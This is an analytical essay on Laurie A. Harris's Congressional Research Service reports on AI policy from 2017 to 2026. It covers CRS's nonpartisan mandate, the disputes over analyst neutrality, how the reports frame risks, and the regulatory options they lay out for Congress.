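# Laurie A. Harris's Congressional Research Service Reports on AI Policy: Themes, Framing and Use in Congress

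## The Congressional Research Service and Harris's work there

Laurie A. Harris is an analyst in science and technology policy at the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the nonpartisan research staff of the United States Congress. Harris has written CRS's general reports on artificial intelligence (AI) for lawmakers, from a survey in 2021 to a report on regulation in 2025. Harris is also lead author on a 2026 brief about the AI company Anthropic. CRS does not publish its analysts' opinions on what Congress should do. These documents are of interest for how they frame AI policy, including which issues they raise, in what order and words, and which options they present as open.

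### A nonpartisan staff for a partisan legislature

Congress created the forerunner of CRS in 1914 as a small reference unit inside the Library of Congress. For decades the unit mostly looked up facts and passed on other people's research. A 1970 law gave it its present name and directed it to do more analysis of its own. CRS is still part of the Library and works only for Congress. Any member can ask it a question, regardless of party or seniority.

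Under the U.S. Code, CRS must do its work "without partisan bias", and the Librarian of Congress must grant it "complete research independence". When a committee asks, CRS must help it analyze, appraise and evaluate bills, which includes helping it determine "the advisability of enacting such proposals" and estimate the probable results of the alternatives. The rule against making recommendations comes from CRS's own account of its job, not from these duties. In *The Congressional Research Service and the American Legislative Process*, the Congressional Research Service (2011) stated that its purpose is "to inform, not to persuade" and that it makes no policy recommendations to Congress.

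A CRS author describes a problem, reports what various parties think of it, and sets out options for Congress without recommending one. The options can include doing nothing and often appear under a heading such as "Considerations for Congress".

CRS director Karen Donfried restated the agency's values at a Committee on House Administration hearing on CRS and AI on June 25, 2026. According to the committee, she promised members work that is nonpartisan, objective, authoritative, confidential and timely. She also admitted that these values can conflict. If an office wants a fully cited memo on a very short deadline, CRS may have to call back and ask what the member most urgently needs to know. CRS applies similar standards to AI. It tested six AI models on summaries of about 1,000 bills, and fewer than 3% of the results met its criteria of accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, according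 to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met* (2026).

### Reports, briefs and confidential memos

The letters before a CRS document's number show its format. R marks a full report, IF marks an In Focus (a brief of about two pages), and IN marks an Insight (about 1,000 words). CRS launched the In Focus and the Insight in 2014. LSB marks a Legal Sidebar, which is like an Insight but written by the agency's lawyers. CRS also makes infographics, videos and podcasts.

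Short formats now make up much of the output. In *The Path Toward a More Modern and Effective Congressional Research Service*, written answers to a House subcommittee, then-director Mazanec (2023) counted 280 In Focus briefs and 246 Insights for fiscal year 2022. CRS has no single formal process for matching topics to formats. Analysts use their own judgment, together with their managers, so the length of a report is partly their decision. Analysts start most reports on their own initiative, though a staffer's request can prompt one, according to *What is a CRS report?*, a page on the independent archive EveryCRSReport. A draft goes through several levels of review for accuracy, balance and nonpartisanship before CRS releases it.

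For most of CRS's history, outsiders got its reports only when a congressional office chose to pass them on. CRS management wanted to keep it that way. In a 2007 memorandum obtained by the Federation of American Scientists, then director Daniel Mulhollan argued that routine publication might lead CRS to write reports for a large public audience instead of for Congress. In 2018 Congress passed an appropriations act that ordered CRS to make its non-confidential reports public. The Library of Congress opened a website for them that year and added In Focus briefs in March 2019. In March 2025 it moved the collection to Congress.gov, the official site for federal legislation. The Library of Congress (2026) counted more than 13,500 CRS products there in January 2026. All of Harris's AI reports date from after the 2018 release, so Harris and the reviewers knew that anyone might read them.

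The 2018 law, codified as *Equal access to Congressional Research Service Reports*, excludes any product that the director deems confidential because CRS prepared it in response to a congressional request. That includes the memos CRS writes for single members or committees. If an office leaks or publishes one, CRS staff may neither confirm nor deny that the agency wrote it, under a 2015 policy that the Federation of American Scientists made public. CRS gives most of its advice by phone, by email or in person, which leaves even less of a trace. Mazanec reported more than 57,000 phone and email consultations and 475 in-person briefings in fiscal 2022. Outside readers therefore can't see what Harris has told individual offices about AI, and that advice could be more pointed than anything in the public reports.

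### Neutrality and its critics

The argument over whether these analysts should give opinions began before the service was called CRS. At a congressional hearing in 1945, Ernest Griffith, who ran the reference service, said its experts would prepare studies "without bias and without recommendations". Luther Evans, a senior Library official, objected, comparing an expert's opinion to a physician's diagnosis. Griffith came to agree that the experts could say what they thought and why.

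Louis Fisher, a constitutional scholar who worked at CRS from 1970 to 2006, described how management came to require neutrality in *Oversight of the Congressional Research Service* (Fisher, 2019), a statement to the House. He had testified against bills and helped to draft others, and by his account never heard the word "neutrality" from management in 33 years. After he published a journal article on how Congress and the president had decided on war in Iraq, Mulhollan admonished him in January 2004 for damaging the agency's ability to provide "unbiased analysis to its congressional clients", and management began to direct analysts to be neutral. Fisher thinks this contradicts the 1970 law, because Congress had asked for analysis, and an analyst who finds one side of a question stronger has a duty to say so.

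Kevin Kosar, who spent eleven years at CRS, recalled in a *Washington Monthly* essay that reaching conclusions became "verboten" (Kosar 2015). For a time managers told analysts to end a study with "observations", because "conclusion" sounded too definitive. Analysts padded their work with caveats that one colleague called "weasel words". Kosar mainly blamed Congress, which funds the whole agency. Partisans attacked CRS whenever a finding displeased them, and management remembered that Congress had abolished another of its research bodies, the Office of Technology Assessment, in the 1990s.

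In the best-documented case, CRS issued a report on September 14, 2012, by the economist Thomas Hungerford, who found no correlation between top tax rates and economic growth. Aides to two Republican senators complained about the method, and one wrote that CRS should consider a retraction. CRS withdrew the report on September 28. Roll Call's *Emails Reveal GOP Concerns About Withdrawn CRS Tax Rate Report* (2012) quoted a message in which a senior CRS employee told a colleague, "Now they are asking for the report to come down." Mazanec replied to a Democratic critic that CRS had never withdrawn a report solely at the direction of a member or congressional office, and that the decision was "ours alone".

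CRS reissued the report in December with two more pages, a new section on methodology and the same finding. Roll Call's *Both Sides Claim Victory in CRS Revision of Tax Report* (2012) compared the wording of the two versions. "Millionaires" and "the very rich" had become "high-income tax payers", and Hungerford's statement that "there is no conclusive evidence" of a link had become "this analysis finds no conclusive evidence". A CRS spokeswoman defended such edits, saying that careful word choice, qualified assertions and a balanced tone are part of producing objective analysis without advocacy. Daniel Schuman, a former CRS attorney, saw a longer trend in which managers pushed analysts toward "a survey of what people think" and away from analysis of the options.

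Schuman's distinction is probably the most useful one in the dispute. A survey of views can be fair and still mislead if it gives equal standing to two claims when the evidence favors one of them, a problem critics call false balance. The Federation of American Scientists' *Does CRS Need to “Recalibrate Its Objectivity”?* (2018) quoted a January 2018 letter in which a group of current and former CRS analysts made this complaint. They wrote that on some controversial topics, CRS had become a "neutral compiler of facts and opinions" that did little to assess how credible those opinions were. E&E News reported that when an analyst departed from a preapproved script at a CRS seminar to describe the scientific consensus on the risks of climate change, the front office sent the analyst a memo condemning the move.

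CRS can reasonably answer these criticisms by pointing out that it serves every member of both parties, and that an office that suspects it of taking sides will stop calling. The Hungerford case partly supports the agency because the finding survived, but the report was missing for eleven weeks, including during a presidential election. The critics' evidence is also limited. Kosar and Fisher had both left after disagreements over how the agency worked, Kosar also signed the 2018 letter, and none of their examples concerns AI. Their examples show that CRS has at times rewarded caution, but whether this has weakened the AI reports has to be judged from the reports themselves.

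### What Harris has written

CRS keeps a public list of its AI products, which Harris compiles with Rachael D. Roan, a senior research librarian. The current version, *Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026), is dated November 20, 2026, and has about 75 entries. Harris is named on eleven, more than half of them under the headings for general and generative AI. (Generative AI means models trained on large volumes of data to produce new text, images, sound, video or code.) Colleagues cover defense, health care, finance, elections and intellectual property. Harris also coordinates a separate list of the CRS experts whom congressional offices can call about AI. That list is harder for outsiders to find because CRS had it withdrawn from the federal program that supplies government documents to libraries, according to the catalog record for *Artificial intelligence* (Harris,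 2024).

The table lists the main documents by year of first publication. CRS later revises many of them, sometimes with different authors. For documents on the current list, the last column uses the bylines given there.

| Year | Number | Document | Authorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | R46795 | *Artificial Intelligence: Background, Selected Issues, and Policy Considerations* | Harris alone |
| 2023 | R47569 | *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Data Privacy: A Primer* | Co-written (Ling Zhu and Harris) |
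| 2023 | IF12426 | *Generative Artificial Intelligence: Overview, Issues, and Considerations for Congress* | Harris alone |
| 2023 | R47644 | *Artificial Intelligence: Overview, Recent Advances, and Considerations for the 118th Congress* | Harris alone |
| 2024 | R48262 | *Artificial Intelligence: CRS Experts and Points of Contact* | Harris as coordinator |
| 2025 | IF12968 | *Competition and Antitrust Concerns Related to Generative AI* | Co-written (Clare Y. Cho, Harris and Zhu) |
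| 2025 | R48555 | *Regulating Artificial Intelligence: U.S. and International Approaches and Considerations for Congress* | Harris alone |
| 2025 | IF13051 | *DeepSeek and the Race to Develop Artificial Intelligence* | Harris alone |
| 2026 | R48909 | *Artificial Intelligence: CRS Products* | Co-compiled (Harris and Roan) |
| 2026 | IF13217 | *Federal Government and Anthropic: Considerations for AI Innovation and Competition* | Co-written (Harris and others) |

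The general reports of 2021 and 2023 no longer appear on the product list. An earlier version from February 2025, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the same two compilers, still included them. By April 2026, the 2025 report on regulation was the only full-length general report by Harris that CRS was pointing Congress to.

### How to read framing in a CRS document

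A CRS author may not make recommendations but still decides what a report includes. The headings show which topics the author treats as issues. Their order and the length of each section roughly indicate how much weight the author gives them, especially in a two-page brief, where including one paragraph means leaving out another. Attributing a claim to others, as in "some stakeholders argue," distances the author from it, while stating it flatly in the author's own voice treats it as settled. A reader can also check which policy options the author lists, which are given a drawback, and which are missing although people were proposing them in Congress at the time.

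The summary at the head of the product list begins with AI technologies that "are demonstrating potential benefits" across the economy, then turns to the "concern" that AI has generated over misinformation, jobs, and social, ethical and security risks. It presents the benefits as already under way and the risks as a worry, without specifying whose. The February 2025 version had "many potential benefits", but the word "many" does not appear in the April 2026 version, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

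That change may mean little. Harris may have become less enthusiastic about AI, Roan may have shortened a sentence, or an editor may have thought "many" sounded promotional. The rest of the passage stayed almost word for word the same through November 2026, even as the list grew to include a brief on an executive order about controlling advanced AI. That looks more like stock language than a judgment made afresh each time. Patterns across several documents, or a change in which options Congress sees, are much better evidence than one adjective.

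Even a solid pattern in the reports is only weak evidence of Harris's own views. CRS requires every analyst to write even-handedly about AI regulation, whether that analyst privately wants strict rules or none. Hungerford's report shows how much review can change the wording without changing the finding, and someone who read only the second version could not have told which phrases were Hungerford's. In co-written briefs, the wording may also be a co-author's. There is little outside the reports to compare them with. CRS lets its staff publish privately if there is no conflict of interest with their duties, but Mulhollan fired a division chief, Morris Davis, in 2009 after Davis criticized military commissions in a newspaper, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Behind the Scenes at the Congressional Research Service* recounts. Members of the public cannot ask an author either, because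 CRS staff are by law available only to Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *About Site & FAQs*.

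## The general surveys of 2021 and 2023

Harris was writing about AI for Congress well before the first full-length survey. Harris alone wrote the October 24, 2017 version of *Overview of Artificial Intelligence* (IF10608), a two-page Congressional Research Service In Focus. Its policy section starts from the need for "crafting a balance" between rules that reduce social and ethical risks and an environment that lets AI develop "without hindering innovation". Nearly all the options that follow would support AI development, such as research grants, prizes, tax incentives, federal datasets for developers, easier hiring of AI experts and better coordination among agencies. Harris also suggests retraining workers who lose their jobs. The paper mentions concerns about privacy, ethical use and accountability for automated decisions but offers no options for addressing them.

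Restrictions get more attention in two documents on single uses of AI that Harris co-wrote for the Congressional Research Service in 2020. In *Federal Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, Kristin Finklea, Harris and Abigail Kolker put accuracy first among the concerns, including errors that might vary by race, gender and age. They gave one section to possible limits on police use, which San Francisco and other governments had already adopted. They also noted that nobody knew how often police used the technology at each stage of a criminal case. *Deep Fakes and National Security*, by Kelley Sayler and Harris, treated AI forgeries as a security problem with implications for the regulation of social media. A later version includes the arguments of some analysts against regulation, who thought that new rules could burden platforms or violate free speech rights and that existing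 law was enough.

### The 2021 survey

The Congressional Research Service published Harris's 43-page report *Artificial Intelligence: Background, Selected Issues, and Policy Considerations* (R46795) on May 19, 2021. Harris defined AI broadly as computer systems that behave in ways "commonly thought to require intelligence", for example by learning, solving problems or pursuing goals under uncertain conditions. She wrote that a definition in a bill has to be wide enough to fit later technology, but narrow enough for people to tell whether the law covers them. Congress had already written two definitions, the first of which, in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019, built on four possible goals for AI: to think like humans, act like humans, think rationally or act rationally. The second, in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, covers machine-based systems that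 make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that humans define.

Harris described the systems of the day as narrow AI, which engineers tailor to particular tasks. She wrote that most analysts thought general AI, which could perform a range of cognitive tasks, was unlikely "for a decade or longer". The 2017 brief had put this at "decades". By late 2026, however, general-purpose models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The 2021 survey mostly covers the risks of limited systems that people misuse or trust too much. It mentions superintelligent AI once, in a quotation from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who thought the greater danger was giving AI too much autonomy without understanding its limits.

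The summary lists both benefits and risks. AI can process data faster and draw insights from it, support human decisions, make complex systems perform better and improve safety for people in dangerous jobs. But AI systems may perpetuate or amplify bias, may be unable to explain their decisions fully, and often depend on vast datasets that are hard for researchers to get. Harris added that stakeholders doubted whether there were enough skilled workers and whether current laws were adequate. The summary uses "can" for the benefits but "may" for bias, although the last chapter documents bias that researchers had already measured.

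The report uses the term "black box problem" in two senses. In the summary, it means an inability to assess and understand AI systems that can result from all these challenges together, apparently including the shortage of experts and the gaps in the law. In the body, it means only that a system cannot fully explain its decisions, which matters most when health or safety is at stake. This narrower sense is the usual one, and Harris treated the problem in this sense largely as one for research. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) was working on systems that could explain their actions to users, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had drafted principles for such systems. A 2020 executive order also directed agencies to make sure that experts and users could understand the agencies' AI.

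The sharpest disagreement in the report is about how fast AI should advance. Some stakeholders wanted to slow its development and use until research, policy and preparation caught up. Others replied that AI would make lives safer, healthier and more productive, so the government should support it broadly and spend more on it. Harris did not name anyone on either side. The dispute appears only in the summary, and none of the options later in the report would slow AI development as a whole.

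Most of those options would have the government fund research, coordinate agencies or help set standards. This partly reflects what Congress had just done in the 2020 act, which set up a coordinating office and an advisory committee, directed the National Science Foundation to support a network of research institutes, and told NIST to develop a risk management framework. Harris wrote that Congress might decide it needed no new legislation for now and oversee the act instead, or it might decide that the speed and spread of AI called for more action.

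### Workers, research money and standards

The chapter on the workforce comes first and is the longest of the four, at about seven pages. It covers the worry that AI will take people's jobs and the nearly opposite worry that too few people know how to build it. The Congressional Research Service reported deep disagreement about job losses. One journalist had collected 19 studies, which forecast between 1.8 million and 1 billion lost jobs and between 1 million and 890 million new ones. Harris gave three reasons for the confusion. Studies define AI differently and often group it with robots and other automation. They cover different countries, periods and kinds of work. And nobody can be sure which tasks AI will be able to do next. Earlier research on automation had found low-wage manual workers most at risk, but Harris cited a 2019 Brookings study in which AI seemed likely to affect well-paid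 office workers more.

The evidence of a shortage of experts was more concrete but less neutral, since much of it came from employers and market research firms. According to one 2019 estimate, there were about 144,000 AI job openings in the United States and only 26,000 specialists looking for work. Technology companies were also hiring professors away from the universities that train new experts. The options for Congress, which address both worries, are to collect better labor data, support retraining, and attract AI experts to government through scholarships that students repay with federal service. Harris mentioned drawbacks of the scholarships, including that students have difficulty finding them and must repay the money if they leave early. None of the options would limit how employers use AI to replace workers.

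The chapter on international competition is mainly about how much the government should spend on research. Harris was cautious about claims that China was far ahead in public spending. A Georgetown University center had estimated that the Chinese government spent a few billion dollars on AI research in 2018, well below the tens of billions that others had suggested. The American figures were uncertain too. An early section puts defense spending on AI research at $5.0 billion for fiscal 2020, while this chapter gives about $4 billion for the same year and refers back to the earlier discussion. Advisers to the president wanted to raise non-defense spending from $1 billion to $10 billion a year by 2030. Harris compared such plans with an older effort to double funding for the physical sciences, which Congress never fully funded. Opponents of that effort had worried about the national debt or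 preferred tax credits and lighter regulation.

American technology standards are mostly voluntary, and private industry leads in writing them. NIST takes part, supplies expertise and helps bring the results into federal policy. Harris described fears that China's growing influence on international standards would reduce American companies' sales and embed Chinese values in the standards on matters such as privacy and civil liberties. The policy options in this chapter come largely from NIST's plan, which called for more research, coordination and partnerships. Harris suggested that Congress oversee NIST's work on them.

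### Ethics and the types of bias

Ethics, bias, fairness and transparency come last and take up about four pages. The Congressional Research Service framed the subject around who defines ethics and who enforces it, and used the criminal justice tool COMPAS to show why fairness is hard to define. COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime within two years. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica found that the tool disproportionately mislabeled Black defendants as high risk. The tool's developers answered that a high-risk label was equally accurate for Black and white defendants.

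Both claims can be true at once. Suppose a tool assesses two groups of 100 people, and 50 people in the first group will reoffend but only 20 in the second. In each group, the tool identifies 60% of those who will reoffend, and 75% of the people it marks as high risk do reoffend. In the first group it marks 40 people, including 10 of the 50 who will not reoffend (20%). In the second it marks 16, including 4 of the 80 who will not reoffend (5%). The label is equally reliable in both groups, but someone who will not reoffend is four times as likely to receive it in the first group. Harris cited a statistical study which found that no tool can meet every such criterion when rates of reoffending differ. The study's author still thought that such tools tended to be more accurate than professional judgment, and wanted developers to prove them free of harmful bias in each setting where courts use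 them.

Harris then explained how bias gets into a system:

- **Historical data.** Past discrimination in jobs or credit can carry over into an AI system's decisions.
- **Unrepresentative data.** Some facial analysis software was often accurate for white men but misclassified darker-skinned women's faces one time in three.
- **Amplification.** Algorithms that learned from two image collections with gender bias in activities such as cooking and sports made the bias stronger.
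- **Proxies.** A variable such as arrest history can stand in for race if police have patrolled some neighborhoods more heavily.
- **Tampering.** Someone can manipulate training data on purpose.
- **Automation bias.** People may trust a computer's answer over their own judgment because they assume it is objective.

In one of the chapter's examples, a few black and white stickers on a stop sign made an AI system misread the sign more than 80% of the time, sometimes as a speed limit sign. This is more a safety failure than a bias, but the survey has no separate chapter on safety.

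According to Harris, transparency may let outsiders find a system's faults, but a full list of the model's parameters might explain little, and too much disclosure could help people game the system or discourage companies from licensing their software. Harris described a compromise, proposed by others, in which outside auditors examine the software confidentially and publish their results. The options in this chapter come closest to regulation. They include mandatory audits or disclosure in areas such as health care and criminal justice, and ways for people to challenge decisions that involved AI. Even here, NIST's role would be to help develop standards and certify auditors, and other options would fund more research or make more data available.

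### Generative AI and the question of regulation

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Harris responded with the Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, an In Focus report (IF12426) published on June 9, 2023. It describes how developers train a large language model by repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. One new concern is that these models tend to make things up, which could spread misinformation. Another is that companies can build many products on one general-purpose model, so its security failures or biases may affect all of them. Harris also cites an estimate that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, cost more than $4.6 million to train. Such costs could leave the most advanced work to large technology firms and shut out universities and startups.

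The brief's original title ended in "Questions for Congress", and its questions fall into five groups. The first includes whether to restrict generative AI in high-risk uses such as mental health therapy. The second covers independent testing, since the largest models were proprietary. The third and fourth cover jobs and access to research resources. The fifth covers regulation, and in it Harris asked how Congress might regulate generative AI "while supporting innovation and international competitiveness".

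In the fifth version of the Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, dated April 2, 2025, "Questions" had become "Considerations". Harris had added security risks such as jailbreaks, which trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. She now suggests that Congress, "in considering possible regulation", might weigh the effects on innovation and competitiveness, which puts more emphasis on the drawbacks of regulating. But she also asks whether companies' tests of their own models are adequate, so the changes do not all favor industry.

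The second general survey, *Artificial Intelligence: Overview, Recent Advances, and Considerations for the 118th Congress* (R47644), came out on August 4, 2023. The Congressional Research Service condensed the subject to 12 pages and referred readers to the 2021 report for more on the workforce, competition, standards and ethics. Harris reused the earlier report's main sentences on benefits and risks almost word for word, including the benefit to people in dangerous jobs and the warnings about bias, unexplained decisions and scarce data. Harris also kept a passage on the slow adoption of AI in health care.

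The text added in 2023 is more direct. Harris wrote that large models "are routinely biased" because they learn from human writing on the internet, and that they are prone to generating false content. The older sentence about bias in AI generally still uses "may". The summary now says that AI requires so much data and other resources that few "beyond a handful of technology companies" can develop it. New sections cover health care, education and national security. In the national security section, Harris quoted congressional testimony by Jason Matheny, head of the research organization RAND, that AI could help people develop cyber weapons and advanced biological weapons. These risks are much graver than any in the 2021 chapter on ethics.

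The 2023 report omitted the dispute over slowing AI that the 2021 report had covered, even though the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had published an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Harris now called "whether and how to regulate AI" a primary consideration. The European Union's draft AI Act, which became law in 2024, would impose broad rules, with stricter ones for riskier uses. In the United States, the proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act would have made some companies assess the effects of their automated decisions. Others preferred to regulate AI sector by sector. The White House budget office had asked agencies in 2020 how they might regulate AI in their own fields, but Harris found that few had published comprehensive answers.

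The 2023 report cites the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's warning that a failure to regulate AI would harm the economy, as well as critics' suspicion that technology companies wanted rules that protected their own interests. Seven AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration that July. Harris ends by asking how Congress could regulate AI while supporting innovation and minimizing harm, and whether existing agencies were enough or the country needed a new one. Jobs, which took up seven pages in 2021, share a final bullet point with disclosure of AI use, testing and trustworthy AI.

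### Counting the bills

The 2023 survey also measures how much AI legislation Congress was considering. For the 118th Congress, the Congressional Research Service searched Congress.gov for "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "facial recognition". It then excluded bills that only mentioned AI, for example in a list of technologies, and divided the rest into bills mainly about AI and bills with at least one provision on it.

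| | 117th Congress (2021–2022) | 118th Congress (to June 23, 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | 235 | 94 |
| Mainly about AI | 34 | 22 |
| With a provision on AI | 41 | 18 |
| Total of substance | 75 | 40 |
| Enacted | 6 | 0 |

The first column covers two years and the second less than six months, so members were introducing AI bills more than twice as fast in 2023. The absence of new laws means little so early in a Congress. The totals include duplicates, and CRS classed 18 of the 40 bills in the second column as identical or nearly identical. A small change in method also affects the result. The June brief on generative AI had counted "at least 50" AI-related bills in the same Congress two weeks before the search that produced 40. The bills ranged from AI training for federal employees to a ban on letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons, and some would have required disclosure of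 AI use in political advertisements.

### Biden's executive order

While Congress debated, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024) uses tables to show which agency had to do what, and by when. According to the report, the order directs more than 50 federal entities to take over 100 actions in eight areas. Harris wrote it with Chris Jaikaran, a cybersecurity specialist at the Congressional Research Service, which issued the first version, R47843, on November 17, 2023.

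| Policy area | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | 27 | Commerce Department to make developers of the largest models report on training and testing |
| Innovation and competition | 21 | National Science Foundation to test a shared research resource |
| Worker support | 4 | Labor Department to publish practices that limit harm to employees |
| Bias and civil rights | 9 | Justice Department to report on AI in criminal justice |
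| Consumer protection | 9 | Health department to start a safety program for AI in health care |
| Privacy | 6 | NIST to write guidance on privacy-enhancing technologies |
| Federal use of AI | 29 | Large agencies to appoint chief AI officers |
| International leadership | 6 | Commerce Department to plan the promotion of AI standards abroad |

Worker support has the fewest requirements, but 15 of the 29 requirements on federal use concern hiring or training AI staff for the government. These address the shortage of experts that Harris described in 2021.

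The order also gave the government a stronger role than either survey had given it. It used the Defense Production Act to make companies report on the most powerful models and on large computing facilities. The threshold for models was 10^26 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) in training. Harris and Jaikaran cited researchers who estimated that no model had yet reached that threshold, though OpenAI's GPT-4 was just under it. Cloud companies would have to report foreign customers who trained AI systems on American computers. The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the copy of the order that Biden sent to Congress, describes it as a further step in an existing national emergency over cyberattacks.

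Biden's order could set deadlines for executive departments, but it only encouraged independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission to consider new rules. Harris and Jaikaran listed those suggestions below the tables, separately from the binding requirements. They offered no considerations for Congress, such as whether to write any of the requirements into law. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

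## The 2025 report on regulation and the 2026 brief on Anthropic

On January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, Trump revoked Biden's AI order, ending the requirement that developers of the largest models report to the government on how they trained and tested them. Three days later he signed an order that made "global AI dominance" national policy and called for an action plan. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (R48555) came out on June 4, 2025, while officials were still writing the plan. Harris wrote that the administration had signaled a move toward "what it characterizes as pro-economic-growth AI policies", perhaps with a smaller federal role. Harris added that it was "to be determined" how far agencies' work under Biden's order would support the new aims.

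The 2025 report is entirely about regulation, which was one topic among several in the earlier surveys. Harris calls AI "neither inherently good nor inherently bad" and uses "can" for both its benefits and its risks, whereas the 2021 summary used "can" for the benefits and "may" for bias. The benefits she lists are more productive workers, faster research and better responses to cyberattacks. The risks are lost jobs, harm to civil liberties from bias or from using a system outside its purpose, and loss of privacy through surveillance.

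### The case for broad regulation and the case against

Supporters of broad regulation want one set of AI rules for the whole economy. They argue that it would reduce legal uncertainty for developers and increase public trust in AI, both of which would help innovation. They also make the more obvious argument that AI systems might behave dangerously or unpredictably, that people need protection from discrimination, and that someone has to be liable for a system's mistakes. But Harris gives that argument only in the body of the report, and the summary and introduction include only the argument about innovation.

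Opponents reply that the industry is already regulating itself and that agencies can apply existing laws to AI. They think it is hard to write good rules for a technology that changes so fast and has so many uses. They argue that new rules would be hardest on small companies, which have less money for compliance, and might discourage experiments that would make AI safer. They also worry that the United States could lose its lead to China.

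Other analysts call the choice between regulation and innovation a false dichotomy. They prefer a mix of targeted, flexible measures that depend on the technology and how people use it. Harris gives this view last in both the summary and the introduction, with no rebuttal. This is about as close as Harris comes to favoring a position in the report, though it may just be a natural order for three opinions. Harris cites nobody for this view in the introduction, but a little later quotes an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, about moving beyond the "Regulation/Deregulation Trap".

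Congress had done little to regulate AI. Since the 115th Congress began in 2017, members had introduced hundreds of bills containing the term "artificial intelligence". By May 2025 fewer than 30 had become law, and nearly half of those were provisions in spending or defense legislation. None gave an agency broad power to regulate AI or prohibited any use of it. Most of the laws that Harris describes fund research or cover the government's own AI. One requires agencies to keep inventories of their AI uses. By January 2025 these inventories listed more than 1,990 uses. Agencies were slow to comply even with these rules. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, made 35 recommendations about them in December 2023, and 31 were still open in May 2025.

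Harris also wrote that many recent bills in Congress relied on voluntary guidelines and on companies' reports about their own tests, "rather than prohibitions or independent evaluation". This is one of the more pointed sentences in the report, because Harris tells members what their bills lack.

### Three types of rule

Harris sorts the possible rules by what they apply to.

Some rules regulate the AI technology itself. The main example is the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations in Biden's order. xAI's Grok-3 had passed that threshold by May 2025. Harris wrote that such rules might allow more targeted oversight, but might also be rigid and miss some risks even in the short term because AI changes so quickly. The number of operations is also only a proxy for what a model can do, so if developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing, those models will fall below the threshold.

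The Algorithmic Accountability Act, which Harris had described in 2023, would have required assessments of large companies' automated decisions in areas such as housing, jobs and credit. The requirement would have applied whether or not a system used AI, so regulators would not have had to decide what counts as AI. Critics objected that the act would exempt smaller companies, some of which sell such systems to state and local governments. Harris suggested that Congress could instead apply the rules to every company and help the small ones comply.

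Some of the bills Harris lists address uses of AI within one sector. The Preventing Deep Fake Scams Act would set up a task force on AI in financial services, and other bills cover elections and health care.

Harris gives drawbacks for the first two types but none for sectoral rules, which a bipartisan House task force had endorsed in December 2024. The omission would matter more if the financial bills that Harris cites imposed real regulation, but they would only create a task force and a strategy.

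### Four governments compared

| | Main approach | Example |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Existing agency powers, voluntary commitments from companies, and state laws | A Federal Trade Commission settlement barred the drugstore chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years |
| United Kingdom | Existing regulators apply common principles in their own sectors | Five principles, including safety and fairness, that are not themselves law |
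| European Union | One broad law, with stricter rules for riskier uses | A ban on social scoring, and fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global turnover |
| China | Separate rules for particular technologies, with heavy state involvement in companies | Mandatory labels on AI-generated content from September 2025 |

The EU's AI Act also sets a computing threshold, but at 10^25 operations, a tenth of Biden's. Developers of models above it have extra duties, such as reporting serious incidents. Many models had passed the threshold by May 2025.

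The body of the report describes some critics who think the AI Act does too little to protect fundamental rights and others who complain about the cost of compliance and delays to new products. It also describes analysts who expect the act to help European developers, who would have one set of rules to follow instead of 27 and could advertise their products as trustworthy. The summary mentions only the concern that the act creates barriers for companies. Many congressional staff probably read only the summary, so they would not learn that some critics think the act is too weak.

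### The options for Congress

Congress could keep relying on existing law. Four federal agencies jointly declared in 2023 that their powers covered automated systems, and the Rite Aid case shows how an agency might use them. Developers would face no new federal burden, but states would continue to pass their own laws, and companies would have to comply with all of them. Congress could also ask for a review of whether agencies have enough power, or require a plan that gives each agency its own responsibilities for AI safety. The federal government has had such a plan for biotechnology since 1986.

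If Congress wanted new rules, it could require impact assessments, outside audits or labels on AI-generated content. Harris also cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who told a Senate hearing in 2023 that a new agency should license the most powerful AI projects and be able to withdraw those licenses. Analysts suspected that such a system would protect large companies by making it harder for startups and open-source developers to compete.

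Other options would support AI development. Congress could have NIST adapt its voluntary risk framework for small businesses or particular industries, or make permanent a pilot program that gives researchers access to computing power. It could also create regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision while exempt from certain rules. Finally, Congress could align American rules with those of like-minded countries, which might make trade and oversight easier. Harris weighs this alignment against the pressure to compete and mentions warnings of a "race to the bottom", in which developers neglect safety to move faster.

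The Congressional Research Service did not include any proposal to pause or slow AI development, although the 2021 survey had reported that some people favored doing so.

### From safety to security

According to the summary, the Biden administration's focus on AI safety "appears to be shifting toward security concerns" under Trump. Harris borrows a definition of safety from an international standards body: a safe system does not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment. The report does not define security. Chris Jaikaran and others defined it a year later in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They gave alignment with human values as an example of safety, and protection of AI systems from cyberattacks as an example of security. They also found that the shift toward security was continuing.

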